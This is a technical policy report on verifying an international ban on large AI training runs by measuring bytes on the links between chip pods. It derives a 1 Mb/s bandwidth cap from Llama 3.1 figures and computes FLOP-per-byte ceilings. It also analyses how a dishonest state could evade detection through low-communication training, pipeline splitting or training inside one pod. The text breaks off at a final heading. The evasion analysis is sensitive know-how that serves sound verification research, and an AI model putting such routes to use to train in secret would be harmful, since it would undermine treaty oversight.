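# Byte Counts or Detailed Traffic Analysis for Verifying Limits on AI Training

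## The agreement to be checked and what network traffic reveals

Byte counting is a proposed method for checking what an AI data center is doing by measuring how much data crosses its links, without reading that data. Its proponents want to use it to verify an international agreement that would ban large AI training runs but let countries keep running the models they already have. Training a large model normally spreads one job over thousands of chips, which must exchange results every few seconds, while groups of chips that answer users' requests can work almost independently. A pod is a group of chips with fast links inside it and monitored links to everything outside. The question is whether a verifier can detect banned training from only the number of bytes leaving each pod.

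### The ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, and the scale of a training run is commonly measured by its total FLOP. The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and monitoring, and further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

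The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters. That covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns general patterns from large datasets. A byte count suits the ban on pre-training best. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype of the method and warn in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the difference in traffic holds mainly for pre-training that updates all of a model's weights.

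Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips used as the unit of measurement) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so Scher and colleagues consider smaller clusters an impractical way to violate the agreement. Inside declared facilities, the draft lets inspectors measure network traffic and restrict the bandwidth between chips, expressly to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. According to the commentary, power, heat and bandwidth readings taken from outside are likely to give "some clues", but reasonable assurance will likely require a combination of methods such as cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors on site.

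### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that owns and operates the data center, and the verifier is the party that demands evidence. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government acting together with all of its domestic companies. A dishonest prover would train in secret while appearing to comply, and a dishonest verifier would use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data.

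The prover has good reason to guard its model weights, code and data. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without having paid for the training. The code and data would help a rival train its own model. Scher and colleagues add military secrets and users' private data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, therefore treats confidentiality as part of the problem from the start. It also divides the verifier's task into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. A byte count can help check for undeclared use in known data centers, but it can't help find hidden ones.

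A prover who wants to remain in the agreement must avoid being caught even once. Cankaya applies a principle from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A measurement therefore doesn't have to make secret training impossible; it only has to make any run large enough to matter either likely to be detected or too slow to be worthwhile.

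### Training, inference and the data they move

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. During inference, a finished model passes input tokens through its successive layers (the forward pass) and produces new tokens. Its weights stay the same. Training adds a backward pass, which computes a small correction, called a gradient, for every weight. A full set of gradients therefore takes up about as much space as the model.

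Developers spread training over many chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and all the groups then average their gradients before the next step. Every group therefore has to send and receive a full set of gradients at every step. Inference needs no such exchange, because one copy's answer to a user does not depend on what the other copies are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, produces about 1.5 million times as much traffic between pods as inference does, before any compression.

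Pipeline parallelism divides the model among groups of chips instead of copying it. One group holds the first layers, another the next layers, and so on. The groups pass intermediate results (activations) forward and the matching gradients back. This takes far less data than exchanging gradients for every weight, but much more than sending tokens, because each token travels between layers as a long list of numbers (16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B). Other methods split individual layers among chips and need very fast links. Large-scale inference also uses these methods, so heavy traffic among a few dozen neighboring chips is normal for both training and inference and does little to help a verifier tell them apart.

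The main threat to byte counting is low-communication training. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group trains alone for perhaps 100 or 500 steps and only then shares the accumulated change in its weights. Compressing what the groups share reduces the traffic further. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over ordinary internet connections is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the decentralized projects attempting it are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. The second finding does little to reassure a verifier, because a state with large declared data centers already has the chips and lacks only the bandwidth that the agreement takes away.

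The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than it used to be. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model generates attempts at a task and then undergoes comparatively little weight updating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says monitoring can currently tell training from inference by their computational signatures, but warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for governance as inference-time computation and fine-tuning become more powerful.

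### Where the links run

Network engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a hierarchy of links. Chips within a server communicate over short, very fast connections, often copper, and in some newer designs the copper network joins all 72 chips in a rack. Switches connect servers and racks into pods, and further switches connect the pods, usually over optical fiber. A few fiber lines leave the building. Storage often has a separate network, which carries datasets, saved copies of a model in training, and the weights that a pod must load before serving users. Some operators keep these networks physically separate. Others merge them, so a single meter counts several kinds of traffic together.

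A meter counts only traffic that reaches its level of the network and misses whatever stays below. Byte counts at the edge of the building are therefore a poor way to detect training, because the traffic that would reveal it passes between pods. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an early proposal for using cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, lists limited traffic to and from external networks among the expected signs of a frontier training run. A building full of chips used for training may well send less data to the outside world than one serving millions of users.

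How much the traffic between pods reveals depends on the size of the pod. Scher and Thiergart use a pod of 128 H100s as their example. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for enforced bandwidth caps, models a pod as one rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips. Google builds pods of more than 9,000 of its own chips, and Cankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could finish inside one without using a link between pods. Even the smaller pods leave some room for training that this traffic would not reveal. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, then 128 need about three months at the same efficiency, and no gradient has to leave the pod.

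### Four levels of observation

Data crosses a network in packets. Each has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the data itself. Encryption normally scrambles the payload but leaves the information needed for delivery visible. A verifier can choose how much of this to record.

| Level | What the verifier records | What encryption hides | What it exposes about the prover |
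|---|---|---|---|
| Byte count and link utilization | Total data per link and period; average rate as a share of capacity | Almost nothing, since the volume barely changes | How busy each pod is and when; with other facts, a rough idea of model size |
| Flow records | Source, destination, start time, size and duration of each transfer | The payload, and the endpoints too if a tunnel bundles many transfers together | Which chips work together, how many jobs run, how the prover divides up a model |
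| Packet-level features | Size, time and order of individual packets | The payload; masking the rest takes padding or delays | Clues to which model is answering and what kind of request it received |
| Content | The payload, in full or as a short fingerprint (a hash) | All of it, unless the prover supplies the keys | Weights, data and user requests if the verifier can read them; very little if it receives only hashes |

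A byte count exposes the least, but it can still reveal something about the model. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that for GPT models in which every weight takes part in every step, one can calculate the traffic between each pair of chips without running the model, from its architecture and how it is divided among the chips. A verifier who knew how the model was divided could work backwards from the traffic to its size. A verifier who didn't would find that many combinations of model and layout produce the same total. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial that follows training data from raw text to bits on the wire, notes that descriptions of models often omit these details. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that traffic totals could leak something about the models in use, but think the risk is easy to reduce.

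The same ambiguity limits what a total can prove. Loading a model's weights into a pod, which is an ordinary part of serving users, moves about as many bytes as delivering one full set of gradients for that model. A flow record helps to tell them apart, because the weights come from storage, once and in one direction, while gradients go back and forth among the same chips at every step. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a diagnostic system for companies that rent out chips and cannot see what their tenants run. Because only chips in the same training job exchange data, the system can group chips into jobs from as little as a minute of flow records. The records miss traffic inside a single machine, because it never reaches a switch. The disadvantage for the prover is that which chips communicate follows directly from how it has arranged its training, and this arrangement may be a trade secret.

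Packet timing and size reveal information even when every payload is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests how well an eavesdropper can identify a model, a category of prompt or a task shared among several AI agents from encrypted traffic alone. It measures, among other things, the response timings of ten models given one fixed prompt, over 100 trials. These attacks target traffic between users and models, so a verifier analyzing traffic at this level would gain information partly by reducing the privacy of the prover's customers.

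The content of the traffic would settle most questions, but it is what the prover least wants to hand over. The usual solution is to give the verifier hashes, short codes that identify data without disclosing it. In the design of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a device on the outside links produces the hashes, and the original data later goes into a secure cluster that checks it without showing it to the verifier. Encryption is less of an obstacle than it might seem. According to Cankaya, most frontier computing runs on unencrypted internal networks, and where traffic is encrypted, the operator usually holds the keys and can release them afterwards. The exception is hardware that hides the keys even from its operator, and Nvidia is moving toward such hardware.

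### How much detail a verifier needs

Scher and Thiergart argue that total traffic is enough to check a rule that forbids only large-scale training, because the verifier needs to know only whether pods exchange more data than serving users requires. It can learn this without access to algorithms, weights or data. They would also cap the rate of exchange, so that a forbidden run takes, say, 100 times as long. Lucid Computing favors a cap too, mainly because it is quick to deploy and requires no one to inspect traffic, but grants that recording the traffic's content and recomputing samples of it could give stronger guarantees.

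Others would examine the pattern of the traffic as well as its amount. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed recognizing frontier training by a combination of tens of thousands of chips, steady utilization, and communication that follows known forms of parallelism. This would distinguish training from activities with similar byte totals, such as loading a model. But a prover who knows which patterns arouse suspicion can try to alter them, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that classifying workloads from non-invasive measurements such as power use will work against a determined state.

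Cankaya thinks verification requires content that someone can check. He expects aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP, to be insufficient against covert development or deployment, and asks for evidence that identifies every forward pass. He and Scher are on the same MIRI team, and much of their disagreement comes from having different rules in mind. Cankaya's examples include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses. Byte counts cannot enforce either list, because approved and unapproved models can produce the same traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the same about their own method. Cankaya's objection is weaker against a ban on pre-training above 10^24 FLOP. The case for using byte totals to check that ban depends on how far a prover can reduce training traffic toward the level of serving traffic, and on how much training fits inside a single pod.

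## The 1 Mb/s limit calculated from Llama 3.1

The idea of limiting the links between groups of AI chips comes from US export policy. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that restricts sales of advanced chips to China, tightened its rules and asked for technical proposals that could justify exempting some products. BIS (2023) gave the example of a product with up to about 256 AI chips that communicate quickly among themselves, but whose traffic with anything outside is limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Buyers could still train small and medium-sized models on it, but would struggle to combine many such products into a cluster to train a very large model. Restricting one direction is enough to obstruct ordinary data parallelism, because every pod has to both send its gradients and receive the average.

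Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version of this in January 2024, called the Fixed Set. Chips in a Fixed Set can communicate at high speed only with each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware could enforce this. A tamper-resistant component would use cryptographic keys to authenticate the connections in the pod, and the chips would shut down if their firmware changed or an unauthorized chip was added. This makes maintenance difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the pod would also reject their replacements. The paper lists the right pod size and bandwidth limit among the open questions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no current chip enforces such a restriction.

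Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network. They propose a switch on each pod's outside link with two settings, about 1 Mb/s and the normal data-center speed of about 400 Gb/s. Cameras and occasional inspections would confirm which setting is in use. The switch works with chips that operators already own, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to take less than two years to develop, but it requires the prover to let inspectors into the building. A country that leaves the agreement can also restore the fast links at once, whereas a limit built into the chips would remain after a change of policy.

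They also calculated a limit of 1 Mb/s for the slow setting. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second and storage in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 1 Mb/s is 125 KB/s, or one eight-thousandth of the 1 GB/s in the BIS example.

### Gradients and tokens

The calculation uses Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and Thiergart choose a pod of 128 H100s because a group of that size held one copy of the model during most of its pre-training. The pod has to be large enough to hold the model and serve users efficiently. The 405 billion weights fill 810 GB at 16 bits each, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. But a much larger pod could complete a substantial training run without using its outside link.

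In ordinary data parallelism, each pod sends and receives a full set of gradients at every step, which is about 810 GB in each direction at 16 bits per gradient. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a step takes 6.2 seconds, so the link has to carry 131 GB/s each way to keep pace with the computation. The step time is consistent with the other figures for Llama's training. A pod processes 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 131,000 tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, processing them in 6.2 seconds requires about 400 trillion operations per second on each chip. That is 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, which is normal for training.

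Inference moves only tokens into and out of the pod. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 input tokens per second. At that rate, 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s of incoming traffic. 16 GPUs can write about 1,000 tokens per second, so 128 GPUs would produce 17 KB/s of outgoing traffic. To be cautious, Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure for both directions and assume that the operator doesn't compress the tokens. Dividing 131 GB/s by 85 KB/s gives the ratio of about 1.5 million between training and inference traffic.

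They check the 85 KB/s against the rate at which a pod takes in tokens during training, only 45 KB/s. This check is less reassuring than it looks because training includes the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Running only the forward pass at the same efficiency, the same chips could process tokens about three times as fast, at roughly 135 KB/s, which is slightly more than a 1 Mb/s link can carry without compression.

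### The allowance for low-communication training

If training always needed 131 GB/s, the exact limit would hardly matter. Even at the BIS example's 1 GB/s, each gradient exchange would take over 13 minutes, compared with about six seconds of computation. But a prover who wants to cheat would use low-communication training, so Scher and Thiergart estimate how much it could reduce traffic.

The first saving comes from exchanging updates less often. In the original DiLoCo experiments, a model with 150 million weights did about as well as under standard training even though the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. In a follow-up, a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than under standard training when the groups exchanged updates every 125 steps, and worse still when they did so every 500. Another team reported success at 7 billion weights, but Scher and Thiergart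 rely less on this result because the comparison apparently didn't adjust for the amount of computation used. They settle on an exchange every 100 steps.

The second reduction comes from making each exchange smaller. The CocktailSGD method sends only some of the gradients (a random selection and the largest ones) and stores each in fewer bits. In fine-tuning, it reduced the volume 117-fold without harming the result. Scher and Thiergart round this to 100 and multiply it by the first reduction, which gives a total reduction of 10,000-fold. A pod would then have to move 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction, and could do so while its chips carried on computing.

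Reducing traffic brings little benefit in a normal data center, because the chips spend only a small part of their time waiting for data. If communication accounts for 10 percent of the time, eliminating it saves 10 percent. Under a tight cap, communication accounts for more than 99 percent of the time, and almost every reduction in traffic speeds up the run by the same factor. Research on low-communication training therefore matters much more to a verifier than to most developers.

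The cap has to lie between the 85 KB/s that inference needs and the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training needs. Scher and Thiergart choose 125 KB/s, which leaves some room for inference and makes the training run about 100 times slower. The deterrent effect depends on the length of the run. A two-month run would take more than 16 years, but a two-day run would take less than seven months, and 16,384 H100s working at Llama's pace need only about two days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

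The allowance is generous to the prover in some respects. The largest experiment with infrequent exchanges used a model with less than a fiftieth of Llama's weights, and the compression result comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model much less than pre-training does. The two savings also may not multiply, because DiLoCo sends the accumulated change from many steps, which may not compress as well as the gradients from a single step. Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment rough and a large source of error. But the allowance also reflects the methods of 2024, and it leaves only a small margin. Training needed 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference before the allowance and needs about 150 times as much after it. Nearly all of that remaining difference is needed for the cap to achieve its hundredfold delay.

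### Splitting the model between pods

The calculation so far concerns data parallelism. A prover could instead use pipeline parallelism and give each pod different layers. Scher and Thiergart cite earlier work which found that data parallelism is better when network delays are the main constraint, and pipeline parallelism is better when bandwidth is the main constraint. A prover under a bandwidth cap would therefore naturally try pipeline parallelism.

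Pipeline parallelism transfers far less data per token than data parallelism. In data parallelism, a pod processes 131,000 tokens per step, and the gradients exchanged come to about 6.2 MB per token in each direction. In a pipeline, 16,384 numbers represent each token between Llama's layers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 33 KB, and gradients of the same size come back. An inference token takes about two bytes.

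The pipeline moves about 31,000 times as much data per token as inference does, counting both directions. Scher and Thiergart claim only that the difference is at least 1,000-fold, which allows for compression and for models designed to pass less data between layers. Both figures are far below the 1.5 million for data parallelism.

In the paper's example, a prover declares 128 pods of 128 H100s each for inference but secretly trains one very deep model across all of them. The prover designs the model to represent each token with only 5,000 numbers, or 10 KB. A 1 Mb/s link carries 125 KB/s, or 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised this 100-fold, to 1,250 tokens per second, Llama's training cluster would still be about 2,000 times faster, at 2.6 million tokens per second.

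That comparison is fair for a model of about Llama's size, but the model in the example is 128 times as deep. If each pod holds as many weights as the whole of Llama, every token requires 128 times as much computation, and the same chips could train on only about 20,000 tokens per second even with unlimited bandwidth. 1,250 tokens per second is only about 16 times slower than that. The run would still be a poor way to build a model, since in a year it would process only as many tokens as Llama's cluster did in about four hours, but it would keep the chips much busier than the factor of 2,000 suggests. Pipeline traffic depends on how many numbers represent each token, so adding layers inside each pod increases the computation without adding to the traffic between pods.

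Scher and Thiergart acknowledge related weaknesses. As models grow, the list of numbers for each token grows more slowly than the total number of weights, and sparse designs might allow much stronger compression. A prover could also train on very small batches while claiming to serve large ones, to make its traffic look more like inference. In an experiment they mention, a method called SWARM trained models of 1 billion weights efficiently over 500 Mb/s links, so they conclude that a cap needs to be below hundreds of megabits per second to have any effect.

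### How much bandwidth inference needs

The lower end of the range is uncertain too. The 85 KB/s figure comes from testing one model on 16 GPUs and multiplying the result by eight. Scher and Thiergart consider this scaling a major source of error because throughput per chip changes with the size of the pod. They found little public data on large inference clusters.

Google's total token volume provides an independent check. The company processed about 480 trillion text tokens a month, or 185 million per second, and had computing capacity equal to roughly 3 million H100s in late 2025. That is about 62 tokens per second for each H100 equivalent, or 6,200 for a server rack with the capacity of 100 H100s. This comes to 13 KB/s at 17 bits per token, or 25 KB/s as plain text at about four bytes per token. An average rack would need around 20 KB/s, well below the proposed cap.

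This average spreads the tokens over all of Google's chips, including those that were training models, generating video or standing idle. A rack that only answered text requests would need more bandwidth, and still more at its busiest hour. The estimate suggests that 1 Mb/s would be enough for a typical mix of work, but doesn't show that it would be enough for every pod.

| Traffic into or out of a pod | Rate in one direction | Multiple of the cap |
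|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 405B with ordinary data parallelism | 131 GB/s | about 1 million |
| Limit in the BIS example | 1 GB/s | 8,000 |
| Low-communication training, as estimated by Scher and Thiergart | 13.1 MB/s | 105 |
| Proposed cap | 125 KB/s | 1 |
| Reading input with Llama 3.1 405B on 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Average from Google's token volume, for 100 H100 equivalents | about 20 KB/s | 0.2 |

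Smaller models would reach the limit first. A model that uses a tenth as many weights per token needs about a tenth of the computation, so the same pod could read around ten times as many tokens. Its traffic would rise from 85 KB/s to 850 KB/s. More efficient inference has a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving operators smaller pods when they want higher throughput. They would also set separate limits for each direction, since a pod that mainly generates long answers needs very little outgoing bandwidth.

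Images, audio and video are harder to accommodate because they contain far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle them. One option is to restrict most pods to text and supervise the others more closely. Another is to limit only what leaves a pod, so that a model could receive images but reply only in text. Loading a new model under the cap would take about 75 days, so they would allow occasional periods of high bandwidth for it.

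### Whether the limit can keep up with training methods

The most common criticism of bandwidth limits is that advances in training will make them useless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls the long-term value of fixed-set limits "increasingly questionable". It cites work at Google DeepMind that trained models across separate groups of chips with a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and about the same results. It supports such limits only alongside mechanisms that track or restrict total computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the criticism and adds that startups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

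This evidence weakens the case for a 1 GB/s cap much more than for a 1 Mb/s cap. The hundredfold reduction in the DeepMind result would by itself cut training traffic from 131 GB/s to 1.3 GB/s, close to the limit in the BIS example. That is still about 10,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose, and they had already allowed for a reduction 100 times larger.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also states that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training without restricting legitimate high-performance computing. The Llama calculation fills only part of this gap, because it compares training with text inference and leaves out scientific simulations, many of which also exchange large amounts of data between chips. A data center that runs such simulations would need an exemption or another form of monitoring.

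Scher and Thiergart present their figure as an illustration, not a recommendation ready for use. A real limit would require detailed discussions with developers, who know much more about their infrastructure than they publish. In response to the criticism, they say that better training methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens completely, and that the parties can revise the limit as methods improve. A setting on network equipment is much easier to change than a limit manufactured into a chip.

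But there isn't much room to lower the cap. If developers learn to train with another tenfold reduction in traffic, the existing cap would slow them down by only 10 times, and restoring the hundredfold delay would mean lowering it to 12.5 KB/s. That is about a seventh of what the Llama pod needs for reading input, and less than the average calculated from Google's token volume. Operators would have to serve fewer users or compress each token from 17 bits to about two and a half. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is likely achievable, but offer no measurement. If they are right, the verifier could lower the cap at least once more without disrupting text services. If not, 1 Mb/s is already close to the lowest practical limit for a pod of this size.

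A lower limit would not help if training came to consist mostly of inference. Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which developers use most of their computing power to generate high-quality synthetic data and comparatively little to update weights. The pods that generate the data would send and receive tokens, just as they do when serving users, so the cap would not slow them down.

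## How much training compute a byte count can bound

The 1 Mb/s limit comes from one model on one size of pod, but the agreement's limits are in FLOP. A verifier who has measured bytes needs a factor to convert them to FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and point out that a threshold can apply either to total compute, in FLOP, or to processing speed, in FLOP per second. Multiplying the conversion factor by a byte total gives a ceiling on total training compute, and multiplying the same factor by a bandwidth cap gives a ceiling on speed.

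### FLOP per byte

The derivation below is original to this report. It covers data parallelism with one copy of the model in each pod. If the model has N weights and each copy processes T tokens per step, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × N × T operations per copy per step. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same estimate for its own training compute and notes that the true figure varies with the implementation.

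If each of the N gradient values takes up b bytes and the prover compresses the whole set c-fold, a copy sends N × b / c bytes at each exchange. If the copies exchange gradients only once every H steps, a copy performs 6 × N × T × H operations for each set it sends. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives:

FLOP per byte sent = 6 × T × H × c / b

A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much computation per token, but it also has ten times as many gradients to send. The number of weights therefore cancels, and the verifier can convert bytes to FLOP without knowing the model's size, which the prover may want to keep secret.

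Engineers have long used the inverse of this ratio to predict how well a training job will scale. *A Quantitative Survey of Communication Optimizations in Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) divides a job's total traffic by its total computation. Model size cancels out there too, and the result depends on the batch size, the communication method and the number of operations per weight for each data sample.

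Very different jobs can have similar ratios of operations to bytes. *The Life of a Token* gives an example with only eight GPUs. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens per step, half as many as a whole Llama pod, so the small job performs half as many operations per byte. Training with small batches transfers many more bytes per operation. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes eight copies of a 1.2-billion-weight model, each processing 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of 16,384. With 16-bit gradients, the formula gives only about 6,100 FLOP per byte. Over a 200 Mb/s connection, a single uncompressed exchange takes 168 seconds.

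Those 168 seconds assume a ring, in which each copy passes partial sums to its neighbor and sends nearly two full sets of gradients in total. The formula instead assumes a central server, as Scher and Thiergart do, so each copy sends one set and receives one back. A central server is the right assumption for a ceiling because a prover who wants to avoid detection will pick the arrangement that sends fewer bytes.

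### The ceiling for Llama's pods

A Llama pod processed 131,072 tokens per step, which gives about 3.9 × 10^5 FLOP per byte if each gradient value takes two bytes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta combined its gradients at 32 bits, or four bytes per value, which halves the ratio. The 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart allow for low-communication training raises the two-byte ratio to 3.9 × 10^9. At that ratio, a pod that sends 125 KB/s could contribute at most 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second to a joint run, about a hundredth of its normal 5.1 × 10^16.

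The same factor converts the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP into a quantity of data. With ordinary data parallelism, the pods in such a run would send a total of about 2.5 million TB, too much for any verifier to mistake for text. With the 10,000-fold saving, they would send about 250 TB. A pod limited to 125 KB/s can send 3.9 TB in a year, so about 65 pods would have to train together for a year to send that much.

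Without a cap, 250 TB is an ordinary amount of data. About 95 pods that only read text at 85 KB/s would together receive that much in a year. But they would send very little, and even a pod that generates text constantly sends only 17 KB/s, or about half a terabyte a year. Data parallelism requires each pod to both send and receive, so the smaller of its two totals sets the ceiling, and a verifier can't recover that total from their sum.

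Counting incoming and outgoing bytes separately also helps with the occasional fast periods for loading models. If these came once every 48 hours, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, a pod that loaded Llama's full 810 GB each time would receive about 148 TB a year from these loads, nearly 40 times as much as the cap allows in the same direction. In a combined total, the loads would hide almost all other traffic. If the fast setting worked only for incoming data, the loads would not change the outgoing count.

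The ceiling for a joint run is the sum of the ceilings for its pods, but adding pods may not add much compute. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it cut the number of sequences per copy from 32 to 16 to keep the whole batch at 16 million tokens. Each pod then did half as many operations per byte. If the number of tokens between exchanges must stay fixed, every extra pod adds bandwidth but lowers the operations per byte for all the others, so the speed of the joint run under a cap stays the same. For Llama's 128 pods, that speed is 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP per second, only 1.2 times what one pod achieves alone.

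A verifier can't be sure that the batch size has to stay fixed, though. Meta raised it from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training. If a prover could keep 131,072 tokens per pod while adding pods, 1,000 capped pods would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 24 days. The bound on training compute therefore depends on how many pods may run under the cap, as well as on the cap.

### Training inside one pod

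The formula covers only computation whose gradients leave the pod. One Llama pod working alone at full speed for a year performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 percent more than the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which it passes after about seven and a half months. At the faster 8-bit pace that Scher and colleagues assume for small clusters, it would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. At Llama's pace, one pod would take 23 days to pass the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model.

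Memory wouldn't prevent this. Meta's scaling law, extended down to 10^24 FLOP, implies a best model size of roughly 100 billion weights. Training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, because the chips also store gradients and other running values. But 128 H100s together have over 10,000 GB and were able to hold a model four times as large.

With a fixed batch, a cap of 1 Mb/s already makes Llama's whole cluster hardly faster than one of its pods. A cap of 0.1 Mb/s would slow joint training tenfold, but the prover would train inside one pod instead and lose almost nothing. To limit training further, the verifier has to make the pods smaller. To stay below 10^24 FLOP in a year, a pod could have at most 79 H100s at Llama's speed per chip, or 32 with fast 8-bit arithmetic. Either pod could hold Llama's weights, but Scher and Thiergart expect large models to run more efficiently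 on around 128 chips, so the restriction would make every request less efficient to serve. A smaller pod also only delays a violation, since half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time.

Few agreements limit what happens inside a pod. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, five of the eight proposals restrict bandwidth or delay between chips. Only two, both led by Scher, restrict the rate or precision of the chips' arithmetic. Other designs limit memory. Lucid Computing would give each pod no more memory and storage than it needs to serve a model of a set maximum size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* extends monitoring to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI made that change to stop people from training on many small clusters outside declared data centers, but memory limits are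 useful inside those data centers too.

In pipeline parallelism, the compute per byte sent depends on how many weights each pod holds. At Llama's dimensions, a pod in the middle of a pipeline sends about 66 KB of activations and gradients per token. If it holds as many weights as all of Llama, it performs 2.4 trillion operations on each token, or 3.7 × 10^7 FLOP per byte before compression. That is nearly 100 times the figure for ordinary data parallelism. Adding layers to a pod raises the figure further, so the verifier can bound this kind of training only if it knows how much each pod can hold.

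### Link utilization and absolute bytes

Link utilization, the share of capacity in use, is much weaker evidence than a byte total, though a prover might prefer to report it because a percentage seems to reveal less. If each of the 128 chips in a Llama pod has its own 400 Gb/s link, the pod can send 6,400 GB/s. Ordinary data-parallel training needs 131 GB/s, about 2 percent of that. A verifier who assumed that pods using less than 5 percent of their capacity were serving users would miss the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Low-communication training would use 0.0002 percent, which would appear as zero when rounded to a whole number.

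The percentage also depends on the interval over which the verifier averages traffic. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) profiles the training of a 7-billion-weight GPT model across four pods and finds that traffic between pods comes in bursts. At full speed, Llama's links could deliver a whole set of gradients in about 0.13 seconds and then be idle for the remaining six seconds of the step. For the same number of bytes, a meter that averages over a tenth of a second could show nearly 100 percent during the burst, while one that averages over a minute would show 2 percent.

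Even in its busiest minute, a large training job can use less than a quarter of a network port's rated capacity. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe an 800-GPU cluster in Japan on which a single project trained medical language models. They used byte counters on the network cards to find the busiest minute of each of two large jobs. The busiest port carried 22.6 GB/s in a job on 64 servers and 18.9 GB/s in a job on 32, out of a rated 100 GB/s for both directions combined. They warn that averaging over 60 seconds smooths out bursts shorter than a second, so the true peaks may have been higher.

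Much of this kind of traffic might never leave a pod. When Konishi and colleagues ran a GPT-3 training benchmark on 256 GPUs, pipeline transfers accounted for 91 percent of communication time on the chips they profiled, and the data-parallel exchange for less than 4 percent. Each copy of the model occupied 64 GPUs. If every copy had its own pod, the pipeline transfers would stay inside, and a meter on the outside link would register only the small remainder.

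Capacity can also vary. A prover can lower utilization by installing spare links, without sending less data. In Meta's cluster, the links between blocks of 3,072 GPUs had a seventh of the capacity of the links below them, so traffic that used 2 percent of the lower links' capacity would use 14 percent of the upper links' capacity if all of it crossed between blocks. A verifier who knows the exact capacity and the measurement period can multiply them by the utilization to recover the number of bytes, but then reporting utilization has no advantage over reporting bytes.

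### Where the ceiling can fail

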